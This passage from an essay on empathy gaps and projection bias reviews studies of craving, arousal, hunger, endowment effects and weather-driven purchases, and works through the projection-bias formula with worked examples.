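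The craving smokers may have forecast better without understanding themselves better, because they were predicting a state much like the one they were in and could simply report how they felt. The University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?* points out that smokers usually decide to quit when they are not craving. They then have no current craving to guide their forecast, and quitting looks easier than it will be.

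### Looking back

Loewenstein doubted that experience does much to correct these errors, even for a person who has craved cigarettes a thousand times. He quotes the writer Seeburger, who observed that the memory of an addiction's miseries keeps people sober only while it is vivid, and that it fades the longer they stay sober. Osiatynski, who wrote about alcoholism, argued that many alcoholics have to relapse several times before they believe that they cannot control their drinking. In his view, Alcoholics Anonymous helps partly by regularly exposing sober members to newcomers whose suffering is recent.

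In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, Nordgren and colleagues (2006) tested how people explain past behaviour. People in a hot state, such as fatigue, attributed the behaviour mainly to visceral influences, while people in a cold state gave more weight to other causes. The difference appeared whether they were explaining their own behaviour or someone else's, and they could not correct for it even when the researchers told them to.

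Nordgren's team concluded that people in a cold state underestimate visceral influences. The difference between the groups could also arise because tired people exaggerate the effect of tiredness. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would need to know how much fatigue had really affected the behaviour. Under either explanation, people's account of the past depends on how they feel when they give it. This goes beyond the slow forgetting that Loewenstein proposed, because someone's understanding of an old lapse could return with the next craving and disappear again after it.

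The explanations affected how people felt about themselves. Those who blamed a poor performance on visceral factors were more satisfied with it than those who blamed their own character. A dieter who is full and looks back on a binge may therefore conclude that they are weak, when it would be more useful to conclude that they should not shop hungry.

Recent experience can even create an empathy gap. Van Boven and colleagues describe an experiment in which people copied out a mildly funny joke either once or five times. Those who copied it five times found it less funny and also thought it would amuse other people less on first hearing. The joke had amused them a few minutes earlier, but they could no longer judge how funny it would be to someone new to it. Similarly, a nurse who has seen hundreds of frightened patients might underestimate how frightened the next one is.

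### Judging other people

Van Boven and colleagues propose that people make two judgements when they estimate the feelings of someone in a different state. They first imagine how they themselves would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for ways in which they think the other person differs from them. Psychologists had mostly studied errors in the adjustment. On this account, people who know exactly how similar they are to the other person can still be wrong, because they can misjudge how they themselves would react.

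There is good evidence that people try to put themselves in the other person's place. In one study, students read about three hikers stranded without food in Alaska and described how they had imagined the hikers' feelings, and 79% mentioned putting themselves in the hikers' place. In another, 139 students read about either a man with testicular cancer or a woman whose son nearly died at birth, then rated how far they had mentally changed places with that person, from −3 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). The average was 1.27 among women who read about the man and 0.98 among men who read about the woman. About half of all the students said they had been through something similar, and their examples included a bad flu and an unfair grade.

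Van Boven and Loewenstein tested whether people's own bodily state affects these judgements. They approached people at a campus gym who were about to exercise hard for at least 20 minutes, and surveyed some before exercise and others afterwards. Both groups read about hikers lost without food or water. They judged whether hunger or thirst would trouble the hikers more, then answered the same question about themselves in that situation. Of those surveyed before exercise, 57% chose thirst for the hikers and 61% chose it for themselves. Among those surveyed afterwards, the figures were 88% and 92%.

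People's current thirst was related to their judgements about the hikers only through their judgements about themselves. Van Boven and colleagues regard this as strong support for their two-step account, but it is weaker than they suggest because participants made both judgements in a single survey and could have judged the hikers first and then applied that answer to themselves. The study also cannot establish whose judgements were accurate, since people who have just exercised may overrate thirst as easily as rested people underrate it.

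One experiment avoided that uncertainty by giving students a real choice. The researchers offered some students $5 to dance in front of a large audience to Rick James's song "Super Freak", and asked others in the same room to imagine the offer. Everyone also predicted what another student facing the real offer would do. Of the students with the real offer, 8% agreed to dance, while 31% of those imagining it thought they would. The lowest price students said they would accept averaged $53 in the first group and $21 in the second.

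Both groups overestimated other people's courage, but for different reasons. Students who imagined the offer predicted that 36% of the others would dance, only slightly above the 31% who thought they would themselves. Most of their error came from misjudging themselves. Students who faced the real offer knew how unpleasant it was, and nearly all of them refused, yet they predicted that 31% of the others would accept. They believed that embarrassment affected other people much less than it affected them, so people can misjudge others even when they are in the same hot state.

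People may also stop using themselves as a guide when the other person seems too different. In a study described by Van Boven and colleagues, O'Brien and Ellsworth questioned people indoors or outside during a Michigan winter about a politically active student lost on a winter hike. Those outside were more likely to think the cold would bother the hiker, but only if the hiker shared their politics. Van Boven and colleagues count this in favour of their account, but it fits poorly with the idea that people start from themselves and then adjust. Political opinions don't affect how cold a person gets, so participants had no reason to adjust. It seems more likely that they never put themselves in an opponent's place.

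### Whether the gap is equal in both directions

Most of the evidence so far concerns calm people predicting hot states. Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that fewer studies show the reverse error, in which people in hot states mispredict cold ones. They suspect that researchers have neglected it because cold-to-hot gaps bear more obviously on addiction, sex and other behaviour that causes trouble. One exception is a study of coffee mugs, which found both that owners overestimated what buyers would pay and that buyers underestimated what owners would demand.

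*Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* (Fisher and Rangel, 2014) compared the two errors by having people bid money for snacks, varying both how hungry they were when they bid and how hungry they would be when they ate. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full. Full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. The projection-bias model assumes this kind of symmetry, because it uses a single weight, α, for errors in both directions.

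The bids went wrong because people misjudged how tasty the food would be and how much its taste would matter to them. Their view of how healthy it was apparently played no part, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"*. Fisher and Rangel suggest that helping people forecast taste accurately may be more useful than changing how they think about health. They also argue that policymakers should take both errors equally seriously.

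That last conclusion does not follow from equal errors in price. A hungry shopper who overpays for a snack loses 20 cents, while someone who tries heroin because they cannot imagine craving it may lose far more, even if the two misjudge by a similar amount. Loewenstein could therefore be right that mistakes made in cold states have the worst consequences, even if the two gaps are equal in size. It is also unclear whether the symmetry extends beyond ordinary hunger. Badger and colleagues' patients always predicted a time when they would be in need, so their choices do not show how well a craving patient can predict being satisfied.

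### Sexual arousal

An experiment on sexual arousal produced some of the largest differences between hot and cold answers, but it is also one of the hardest to interpret. In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) recruited 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley. The men took home a laptop with a one-handed keypad and answered questions by moving a marker along a line from "no" (0) through "possibly" (50) to "yes" (100). In the aroused condition, they masturbated while looking at erotic photographs and could answer only when they rated their arousal at 75% or more of the maximum.

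The researchers randomly assigned the men to three groups. Eleven answered only while unaroused. Twelve answered while aroused and then, at least a day later, while unaroused. The other twelve answered unaroused, then aroused, then unaroused again. The main results compare the aroused and unaroused answers of the 24 men who answered in both states.

The men answered twenty questions about how appealing they found various sexual activities, partners and stimuli. Sixteen of the answers rose significantly with arousal, and the average across all twenty rose from about 36 to 52. The men also answered five questions about whether they would do morally questionable things to obtain sex, ranging from mild manipulation to serious crimes. All five answers rose with arousal, and their average rose from about 31 to 51.

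The remaining eight questions concerned unsafe sex. Arousal did not significantly change the answers to four of them, which covered factual risks, trust in a new partner and responsibility for birth control. It did change the answers to the other four, which were about condoms. On the two that asked whether the men would use one, the averages fell from 88 to 69 and from 86 to 60. Ariely and Loewenstein suggest that aroused men still know the risks but give them less weight. The eight questions showed no effect when taken together, which is unsurprising because a riskier attitude meant a higher answer on some and a lower answer on others.

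The researchers thought willpower would do little against changes this large and that avoiding the situation would work better. A teenager who sincerely intends to "just say no" may see no reason to bring a condom. The researchers also suggested that jurors, who are not aroused when they reach a verdict, may not understand how arousal affects decisions, but insisted that arousal never justifies sexual exploitation.

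Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, criticised the experiment because nobody could check what the men did at home. The aroused men also had a harder task, since they had to switch between photographs, an arousal scale and questions while masturbating. They might have been too distracted to give socially acceptable answers, or pressed the keys more or less at random. Random answers would average about 50, and on the questions where the original researchers expected an increase, the average had risen from 36 to 53.

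The original figures are some evidence against the claim that the aroused men answered at random. On eight questions where the unaroused men averaged more than 50, the aroused men's average was between 11 and 24 points higher. Random answers would have lowered those averages. Testing the other criticisms required new experiments, and Imhoff and Schmidt ran two in a laboratory with both men and women.

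They took eight of the original sexual questions that had shown large differences, leaving out those about date rape. They also wrote eight questions about non-sexual behaviour that people usually restrain for fear of disapproval. In a pilot study, about 100 people answered all sixteen questions twice, once as they normally would and once as if they hardly cared what others thought. The second instruction raised the average answer from 35 to 41 on the sexual questions and from 20 to 27 on the others. So if arousal merely made people care less about disapproval in general, it should raise both kinds of answer.

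In the first experiment, 84 students listened to either an erotic story or an account of someone's experiences with cats. Those who heard the erotic story gave higher answers to seven sexual questions, with an effect of d = 0.94 for men and 0.51 for women (0.8 is conventionally large and 0.5 medium). Their answers to the non-sexual questions did not differ significantly, but those questions always came last, when arousal might have faded.

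The second experiment, with 86 students, mixed the two kinds of question in random order and used neutral stories that also involved people. Again, only the sexual answers rose, with effects of 0.48 for men and 0.67 for women.

These results exclude people who heard erotic stories without becoming aroused and people who reported arousal after neutral ones. Imhoff and Schmidt removed 16 such people from the first experiment and 19 from the second. With everyone included, the effect in the first experiment shrank but remained just significant (p < 0.05), while the effect in the second was no longer significant (p = 0.11). The exclusions undo some of the benefit of random assignment because they leave a higher share of easily aroused people in the erotic group than in the neutral group. Such people might give higher answers to sexual questions in any state.

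Other attempts have also found weaker effects than Ariely and Loewenstein's 2006 study. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, used explicit videos and imagined romantic scenarios with 91 men and women, and compared arousal with anger, amusement and a neutral state. Arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the 2006 study. Imhoff and Schmidt mention two earlier experiments in which arousal had no clear overall effect. Weaker arousal may partly explain the smaller effects. Participants in Imhoff and Schmidt's first experiment rated their arousal at 32 out of 100 after the erotic story, whereas Ariely and Loewenstein required at least 75. But the Wellington thesis found that people's ratings of their arousal did not match physiological measures, so they are a poor basis for comparing experiments.

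The evidence that arousal raises these answers is therefore reasonably good, though the size of the effect is uncertain and it is harder to say what the rise means. Ariely and Loewenstein considered whether arousal only made men more willing to admit to their desires, but argued that the most embarrassing answers would then have changed most. Embarrassing and harmless answers in fact changed by similar amounts. Imhoff and Schmidt's non-sexual questions provide evidence against a general loss of concern for appearances. Neither argument rules out that aroused people become less shy about sex in particular. Imhoff and Schmidt thought this unlikely, because people who take risks in one area of life tend to take them in others, and they concluded that arousal probably makes sex more attractive.

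If that is right, most of the rise in ratings on the twenty questions about appeal reflects changed wants. A man who finds something exciting when aroused and dull when calm can be correct both times, as the diner is about cake. Ariely and Loewenstein's argument that people predict themselves poorly applies better to the questions about what the men would do. The question of whether a man would use a condom is about a moment when he will be aroused. If he understood how arousal affects him, he would allow for it while calm and give the same answer in both states.

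Twelve of the men had an unusually good opportunity to learn this, because they had answered while aroused in their second session, as recently as a day before their third. Yet their unaroused answers in the third session did not differ significantly from those in the first. This looks like an empathy gap towards a very recent self, although a comparison of only twelve people could have missed a modest change.

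Ariely and Loewenstein suspected that the aroused answers were closer to what the men would do, but they had no way to check. Researchers could check the predictions of students who imagined dancing for $5, because other students faced the real offer, and those predictions were wrong by a factor of almost four. The aroused men were also predicting how they would behave in a situation they were not in, since each was alone with a laptop, with no partner whose reactions he had to consider and nothing to lose by his answer.

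## The projection-bias model

People who mispredict their tastes in another state usually know which way their tastes will change but misjudge by how much. Loewenstein and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula that economists could add to their existing models of saving, shopping and work. They called the error projection bias because people project their present tastes onto the future.

### The formula

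Suppose a person in state s′ is trying to predict the utility of consuming c later, when the state will be s. The correct answer is u(c,s). The person's prediction, written ũ(c,s|s′), is

ũ(c,s|s′) = (1 − α)u(c,s) + αu(c,s′)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the person predicts future tastes perfectly, and if α is 1, the person expects them to be the same as present ones. For values in between, the person predicts the direction of the change in tastes correctly but underestimates its size.

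In the earlier example, eating cake added 2 to the diner's utility when full and 8 when hungry, and the later harm to health subtracted 5. With α = 0.4, the diner at lunch expects the evening's cake to add 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, for a net gain of 0.6 after the harm. The true net gain is 3. The diner underrates the cake but still correctly plans to eat it, so a mild projection bias can distort a forecast without changing the decision. The diner would mistakenly resolve to skip the cake only if α were above 0.5, which would make the predicted net gain negative.

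By evening the diner is in the state that matters for the choice, so s and s′ are the same and the error disappears. People in the model always choose what they currently believe to be best, so it cannot describe Loewenstein's diner who orders the cake knowing that it is a bad idea.

Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people foresee their future state. At lunch the diner knows that hunger will return by eight, but misjudges how it will change the value of cake. Loewenstein and colleagues note that it would make little difference to assume instead that people understand hunger's effect but underestimate how hungry they will be.

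### Estimating α from snacks

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose now what they would receive in a week, and the options were apples, bananas, crisps, a nut snack, Mars bars and Snickers bars. The researchers approached some people straight after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and promised delivery at one of the same two times. This produced four groups of 50. The percentages choosing an unhealthy snack were:

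| | Hungry at delivery | Full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, since those who would be hungry at delivery chose more unhealthy snacks. But their hunger when choosing also affected their choices, even though it would have passed by the time they ate.

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the choices of the two groups whose state stayed the same as true tastes. In those groups, 78% of hungry people and 26% of full people chose an unhealthy snack, a difference of 52 points. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should have matched the 26%, but 42% chose an unhealthy snack. That is 16 points too high, out of a difference of 52, so α is about 0.31. Full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry should have matched the 78%, but 56% chose an unhealthy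 snack. That is 22 points too low, so α is about 0.42.

This arithmetic is only illustrative because it treats percentages as utilities. A percentage measures how many people prefer a chocolate bar to an apple, not how strongly they prefer it. If many people were close to indifferent, a small bias could change a lot of choices. The two figures also don't show that full people predict worse than hungry ones, because the difference between them was well within chance. The percentages are slightly uncertain too, because Read and van Leeuwen also give counts that imply 44% and 54% for the two mixed groups, a difference of one person in each. Using these counts would raise the estimates to 0.35 and 0.46.

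The 78% and 26% may also not be true tastes. A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again, and most people who had picked fruit switched. The numbers who switched imply that 92% of those who were hungry both times and 70% of those who were full both times ended up with an unhealthy snack. If these final choices show what people really wanted, no α between 0 and 1 can reproduce the original plans. The formula implies that people whose state will not change predict correctly, yet only 78% and 26% of these two groups had planned to eat an unhealthy snack.

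Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switching to present bias. People who were hungry when they chose for a future hungry moment could judge from their current appetite what they would want, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their choice of fruit. They seem to have been willing to plan restraint for next week that they would not practise today. The results therefore reflect two errors, present bias and projection bias, and comparing only the advance choices is one way to isolate projection bias.

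### Mugs, illness and other states

The formula also covers states that have nothing to do with the body. People tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect, so owning something can count as a state. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, gave university travel mugs to 19 of 43 Cornell students and asked them for the lowest price they would accept. They asked the other 24 for the highest price they would pay. They then drew a price at random and made every trade that the students' answers allowed at that price, so nobody gained by bluffing.

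On average, the owners wanted $6.37 for the mug and the buyers offered $1.85. When they guessed each other's prices, the owners thought buyers would pay $3.93 and the buyers thought owners would ask $4.39. Both groups knew that the other side valued the mug differently, but they underestimated the difference. The owners' error was 0.46 of the real $4.52 difference, and the buyers' error was 0.44. Half the students could earn $2 by guessing within 50 cents, but this did not make their guesses significantly more accurate.

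These students were making predictions about other people, whereas the formula concerns a person's own future tastes. In a later experiment, Van Boven and colleagues told students to act as agents buying a mug for someone else. Agents who were first given a mug of their own imagined asking a higher price as sellers ($5.91 against $5.06) and offered more for other people's mugs ($6.24 against $5.36). This suggests that misjudging oneself contributes to misjudging others. Loewenstein and colleagues, in a 2002 draft of their paper, also describe direct evidence from an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler. Fourteen participants at Carnegie Mellon looked at a mug and predicted that they would want $3.73 to part with it. Once they had the mug, they wanted $5.40.

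Projection bias may also inflate the prices that owners and buyers actually state. In the draft's model of the endowment effect, gaining a mug brings pleasure and losing one brings sharper pain. Suppose the mug is worth $1 in each of two periods, the pleasure of gaining it is worth $1, the pain of losing it is worth $3, and both feelings last only for the first period. If both foresee this, a buyer should pay up to $3 and an owner should ask for $5. If α is 0.4, each expects 40% of the feeling to last into the second period, so the buyer pays up to $3.40 and the owner asks for $6.20. The actual prices of $6.37 and $1.85 may therefore already include some of the error we are trying to measure, which is another reason to treat the estimates of α as rough.

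The same pattern appears when tastes change over months. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), people who were not patients expected life on dialysis to rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that this gap does not arise simply because patients use the scale differently, since defining the scale more precisely widened the gap and prompting people to think about how patients adapt narrowed it. Following the same people over time gives similar results. A year after receiving a kidney transplant, patients reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, while those still waiting for one reported a higher quality of life than they had predicted.

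### Why people buy too many lasting goods

A tent is worth more to its owner on some days than on others. A sensible buyer would ignore today's enthusiasm and consider the tent's value on an average day, but a buyer with projection bias lets today's enthusiasm influence their estimate of its value on all later days.

Suppose a tent lasts D days and costs P, where P is the value of the other things the buyer gives up to pay for it. Its value on any day varies at random around an average of m̄, and the buyer starts using it the day after buying it. The buyer's mood today doesn't help predict the tent's value on later days, so the buyer should expect m̄ on each of the D days. The true expected value of the purchase is Dm̄ − P.

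In the shop on day 1, the tent feels worth m1 a day. By the formula, the buyer predicts (1 − α)m̄ + αm1 for each later day. Adding up D such days and subtracting the price gives:

perceived value = Dm̄ + αD(m1 − m̄) − P

If the tent lasts 100 days, has an average daily value of 1 and costs 110, buying it loses 10. But on a day when it feels worth 1.5, a buyer with an α of 0.4 overestimates its total value by 0.4 × 100 × 0.5 = 20, and so expects to gain 10.

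When there is only one chance to buy, the error can go in either direction. On a dull day, when the tent feels worth 0.5, the same person would value it at 80 and refuse to pay 90, although buying at that price would bring a gain of 10.

Repeated chances to buy change this. At a price of 110, the buyer in the example mistakenly buys the tent on any day when it feels worth 1.25 or more. If one day in ten is that good, a person has a 65% chance of buying it within ten visits to the shop and a 96% chance within thirty. If the price is instead 90, the tent is worth buying, and if one day in ten is bad enough to put the buyer off, the chance of being put off on all ten visits is one in ten billion. The buyer can reverse a refusal at the next visit but usually cannot undo a purchase, so more visits lead to more unwise purchases and fewer lasting unwise refusals.

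Loewenstein and colleagues propose projection bias as an explanation for impulse purchases of lasting goods. They accept that present bias is a good explanation for why people eat too many potato chips, since the pleasure is immediate and the small harms add up. It is a weaker explanation for buying a tent, because most of the benefit comes later. On their account, sellers also have a reason to raise buyers' enthusiasm on the day of sale and press for a decision before it fades.

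Even without random moods, buyers overvalue purchases whose novelty wears off, an effect the 2002 draft includes. If the tent is worth 1 on the first day and loses 1% of its value each day, its total value over 100 days is about 63, but a buyer in an average mood with an α of 0.4 would put it at 78. Buyers underrate goods that they grow to like, which may be why firms offer free trials.

### Habits and revised plans

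Moods fluctuate whatever a person does, but people create some of their future states by what they consume now. Someone who gets used to restaurant meals needs more of them to feel the same satisfaction. To model this, Loewenstein and colleagues write utility in period t as v(cₜ − sₜ), where cₜ is spending and sₜ is the level of spending that the person has become used to. This habit level adjusts according to

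sₜ = (1 − γ)sₜ₋₁ + γcₜ₋₁

where γ measures how quickly habits form.

Spending more today then has two later effects. It raises the standard by which the person judges future spending, so a given amount brings less satisfaction. It also makes each additional unit of future spending more valuable. Both are reasons to start modestly and spend more as life goes on, unless the person begins with a habit so expensive that it would be better to break it first. People with projection bias underestimate both effects and so spend too much early in life.

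For example, suppose a person has 120 units to spend over three periods, with no interest and no habit at the start. The habit in each later period is whatever the person spent in the one before (γ = 1). Satisfaction follows v(x) = −e^(−x/10), a standard curve on which each extra unit adds less than the last, and α is again 0.4. Rounded to one decimal place, the results are:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
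|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 16.8 | 37.7 | 65.5 |
| Plan made in period 1 | 19.3 | 38.0 | 62.7 |
| Plan remade in period 2 | 19.3 (spent) | 39.2 | 61.4 |

The person spends 2.5 units too much in the first period and plans to make up for it in the third. By the second period, the person is used to spending 19.3 and wants more than expected. Additional spending now looks more valuable in both remaining periods, but the increase is greater for the nearer one, so the person takes a little over one unit from period 3 and spends it in period 2. Loewenstein and colleagues prove that this upward revision happens over three periods when v has this general shape. They expect the same result over longer horizons but have not proved it. Such revisions would help explain why many households save less than they intend.

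The person's true preferences are consistent over time, so someone who followed the best plan in period 1 would still want to follow it in period 2. But a person with projection bias predicts future tastes from a different state in each period. In period 1, the predictions partly reflect the tastes of someone with no habit, and in period 2 they partly reflect the tastes of someone used to spending 19.3. The person therefore maximises a slightly different function in each period and believes each time that it is the right one.

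Projection bias leads people to abandon plans when they mispredict how much more they will want one thing than another. Loewenstein and colleagues prove in the draft that the bias cannot cause people to change their plans if the difference in utility between any two options is the same in every state. If hunger made the diner's evening worse by the same amount with or without cake, the diner would be surprised by how unpleasant the evening was but would still keep to the lunchtime plan.

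Present bias can also make people save less than they planned, but the two biases should have different effects when a person is getting poorer. People with projection bias should then save more than they planned, because they underestimated how much they would get used to spending less, whereas people with present bias should still save too little.

Habits can also affect how long people work. In an example from the draft, a person with an α of 1 has 60 years to live, earns $1,000 for each year of work and enjoys extra leisure after retiring. The person first plans to work for 27 years and spend $450 a year. A year later, having become used to $450, the person plans to work for 29 years and spend $484, and the year after that, for 30 years and $501. The person keeps postponing retirement and ends up working all 60 years.

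Loewenstein and colleagues are wary of relying on this extreme case. In the example people get used to spending but not to leisure, and there is some evidence that real people predict their retirement dates fairly well. Economists have also struggled to find the habits that the model assumes in records of spending over time. Karen Dynan, for example, found none in households' food purchases. Loewenstein and colleagues reply that projection bias would hide habits, because people who do not foresee a habit will not plan around it. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since weak evidence of habits then counts in favour of projection bias.

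### What one α leaves out

The formula uses the same α for every state. It therefore implies that a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at predicting both conditions, which is implausible. It also implies that the error is the same size in both directions, which Fisher and Rangel's bidding experiment supports only for ordinary hunger.

In the 2002 draft, Loewenstein and colleagues suggest two ways to relax these restrictions. One is to give each kind of state its own α, which solves the problem of thirst and cocaine but still makes each error equal in both directions. The other drops α and requires only that predictions lie between present and future tastes and miss by more when the two are further apart. This version allows a full person to predict hunger well while a hungry person predicts fullness badly, but it no longer gives economists a figure to use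 in the tent example.

Noise may be an exception even to the looser rule. People seem to expect to get used to it, but they often become more irritated. When that happens, they have mispredicted the direction of the change as well as its size, so their prediction can't be described as a weighted average of their present and future tastes.

Loewenstein and colleagues also hesitate to treat every effect of the bias as harmful. People who exaggerate how miserable they would be with paraplegia may take more care to avoid accidents, which could offset a tendency to take too little. But Loewenstein and colleagues see no reason to expect such offsets to be common.

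### Whether people know about their own bias

The people in the model don't know that they are biased. This is partly unavoidable, because anyone who knew that a particular prediction was too low would correct it. But people can know about a tendency without noticing it at the time. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a variant, which they call sophisticated projection bias, in which shoppers know that they buy too much when hungry but still believe, on each hungry trip, that they need everything in the basket.

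Common advice suggests that many people have this sort of knowledge. People would not repeat "Never shop on an empty stomach" unless some of them knew that hunger distorts shopping. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that people make many such rules for themselves, such as never buying a car on the first visit to a dealer. In the tent example, buying only if the tent seems worth it on two separate days would cut the chance of a mistake over any two visits from 19% to 1%. The basic model may therefore exaggerate the harm from projection bias, at least in situations familiar enough for people to have a rule.

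Knowing about the bias does not seem to make predictions more accurate. In their first mug experiment, Van Boven and colleagues compared students who had been taught about the endowment effect with students who had not. The first group's lecture had described a nearly identical study. That group misjudged the other side's price by $1.54 on average and the others by $1.17, a difference that was not significant. The researchers did not check how much of the lecture the students remembered.

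In another experiment, practice helped buying agents only with the object they practised on. The agents made offers over five rounds and learned after each one whether they had bid too high or too low. Their offers began too low and rose towards the most profitable level. When the researchers replaced the object with a new one of similar value, the offers started too low again. The agents had not learned that owners become attached to their possessions in general.

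*Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021), which applies the model to decisions about how long to work, also assumes that people are unaware of their bias. But it cites an experiment on present bias by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, in which people became less overoptimistic about their own behaviour after making predictions and receiving feedback. The paper concludes that economists need richer models of how people learn about their biases. Such a model would have to explain why the people in that experiment learned about themselves from feedback, while the buying agents learned only a price.

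## Projection bias in purchases and real decisions

Most field tests of projection bias use the weather. A cold morning makes a warm coat more attractive, but it is a poor guide to how often the buyer will wear the coat over the next few winters. If people order more coats on unusually cold days, they may be projecting today's tastes onto the future, like the tent buyer in the earlier example. Company records let economists look for this among far more people than a laboratory study could include, and those people are spending their own money.

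But extra sales on a cold day could have other causes. The cold may draw buyers' attention to warmth and away from price, an effect that economists call salience. It may teach them something true, such as that their old coat no longer keeps out the wind. It may put them in a mood that they mistake for an opinion of the product. Or they may have planned to buy a coat this month anyway and picked a cold day to do it. Other data can help to tell these explanations apart:

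| Explanation | Sales in the following weeks | Returns, cancellations and early resale | Sales of products that the weather doesn't affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection bias | No offsetting fall | Rise when the weather changes | No change |
| Attention | No offsetting fall | Rise when attention moves on | No change |
| Learning | No offsetting fall | No rise | No change |
| Mood | No offsetting fall | Rise when the mood passes | Change too |
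| Purchases move in time | Fall by as much as they rose | No rise | No change |

Attention and projection bias are the hardest to separate, because they make nearly the same predictions throughout.

### Coats that customers send back

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang examined about two million orders of cold-weather items in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007). Customers were 3.95% more likely to return an item when the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F (about 17°C) lower.

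Suppose a coat costs $100 and is worth $95 to a customer in an ordinary winter. On a bitterly cold day it feels worth $125. With an α of 0.5, the customer predicts that it will be worth $110, halfway between the two, and orders it. The coat arrives on an ordinary day and feels worth $95, so the customer returns it if postage costs less than $5. The customer would not have ordered it on a mild day. Customers therefore place more orders they regret on cold days.

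Customers without projection bias should not be more likely to return a coat if they ordered it on a cold day. They might even be less likely to, since cold spells tend to last and the coat would probably arrive while it was still useful. The result is also evidence against the idea that customers merely chose a cold day for a purchase they had already planned. Conlin and his co-authors fitted a version of the projection-bias formula to the data and estimated that α was about 0.5.

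But the returns could have other explanations. Cold weather may lead people with only a slight interest in a new coat to open the catalogue, and such people probably return more whatever the weather. Returns would then rise after cold days even if nobody had mispredicted their tastes. Customers may also have misjudged the weather. Someone who takes one cold morning as the start of a hard winter will order too many warm clothes, even if they know exactly how much they would enjoy wearing them at any given temperature.

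### Cars, swimming pools and air conditioners

Cars cost much more than coats, and buyers usually keep them for years. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, used records of more than 40 million US vehicle sales. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their working paper, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), reports that people were more likely to buy a convertible when it was warm or sunny and a four-wheel-drive vehicle after a snowstorm. According to Phys.org's *Weather matters when buying a home or car* (2012), sales of black vehicles were 5.6% lower under clear skies than overcast ones.

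The result for black vehicles counts against a simple mood explanation. If sunshine just made people cheerful and readier to spend, it should raise sales of cars of every colour. Learning is harder to rule out, because a sunny test drive may show someone how much they enjoy driving with the roof down.

Dealers seldom take cars back, so resale could be used in place of returns. If people who bought convertibles in unusually warm weather sold them sooner than other convertible owners did, it would be harder to argue that they had learned something lasting from the warm weather. But people also sell cars when they move house or have children, so resale is a much noisier measure of regret than the return of a coat within weeks.

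The working paper also found that a swimming pool raised a house's price by as much as $1,600 more in summer than in winter. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because a summer buyer can swim straight away. If a pool is worth $20,000 to a buyer who discounts the future at 5% a year, waiting six months for it costs about $500, which would leave as much as $1,100 of the difference unexplained.

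Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues (2024), in *Daily temperature and sales of energy-using durables*, tracked what 112,428 users of an Italian online retailer viewed and bought from June to mid-October 2018. On hotter days the retailer sold more air conditioners and fewer clothes dryers, and wind also reduced dryer sales. Neither heat nor wind affected sales of appliances such as washing machines and dishwashers, so the heat did not simply keep people indoors at their computers or make them more inclined to shop.

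Bonan and his co-authors also checked whether hot weather had only brought forward purchases people would have made later, or had shown them that an old appliance was broken. They concluded that their data did not fit either explanation, or explanations based on learning or an urgent need to cool down. But they had no records of returns, so they could not tell whether buyers were later disappointed.

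They favour an explanation based on attention. On hot days, people searched less before buying an air conditioner, and they viewed and bought less efficient models. Projection bias alone does not easily explain this choice, because someone who overestimates how much they will want cool air should expect to run the machine for more hours and so value efficiency more. A buyer whose attention is on cooling, however, may overlook the electricity bill.

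This is a promising way to separate the two explanations, but the evidence conflicts. Bonan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by He and others in which uncomfortable temperatures made people more likely to choose air conditioners with the Energy Star efficiency label, as projection bias would predict. The Italian result may also reflect a change in who was buying, since heat could bring in people who can afford only the cheaper, less efficient models.

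### Health insurance in polluted air

Chang, Huang and Wang (2018), in *Something in the Air*, found that a rise of one standard deviation in daily air pollution increased the number of health insurance policies sold that day by 7.2%. One day's pollution should make little difference to whether a person needs insurance, because pollution varies from day to day and a policy covers illnesses that may be years away.

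Buyers could cancel without charge during a cooling-off period. When the air in that period was one standard deviation cleaner than on the day of purchase, the probability of cancellation was 4.0% higher. This is better evidence than the returned coats because clean air after the sale cannot change who bought a policy. But the improvement is measured from the day of purchase, so it is also large when that day was unusually polluted, and some of the extra cancellations may still come from people who were never very interested.

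The cancellations make it unlikely that smog simply taught people a lasting fact about their health, since they would still know it after the air cleared. Projection bias could explain the cancellations, but so could attention, because people may stop thinking about lung disease once the smog is gone.

CUHK Business School's *Does air pollution prompt people to purchase insurance* reports on a study of supplementary medical insurance in nearly 260 Chinese cities between 2012 and 2016. The researchers suggested that households were not necessarily buying too much insurance, because news coverage of heavy pollution had reminded them of a real need. If so, the people who cancel when the air improves are making the mistake. Cancellations show that how much people value a policy changes with air quality, but they don't show which valuation was right.

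Information about pollution may affect insurance purchases more than the pollution itself. In *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase*, Chen, Yuan and Zhang used the fact that China introduced public, real-time pollution readings in different places at different times. Once residents could see the readings, higher pollution made them more likely to buy private health insurance. If coughing and haze had been enough to change people's minds, publishing the readings should have made little difference. However, the study used household surveys, so it is not direct evidence of why sales jump on particular days.

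### Campus visits in bad weather

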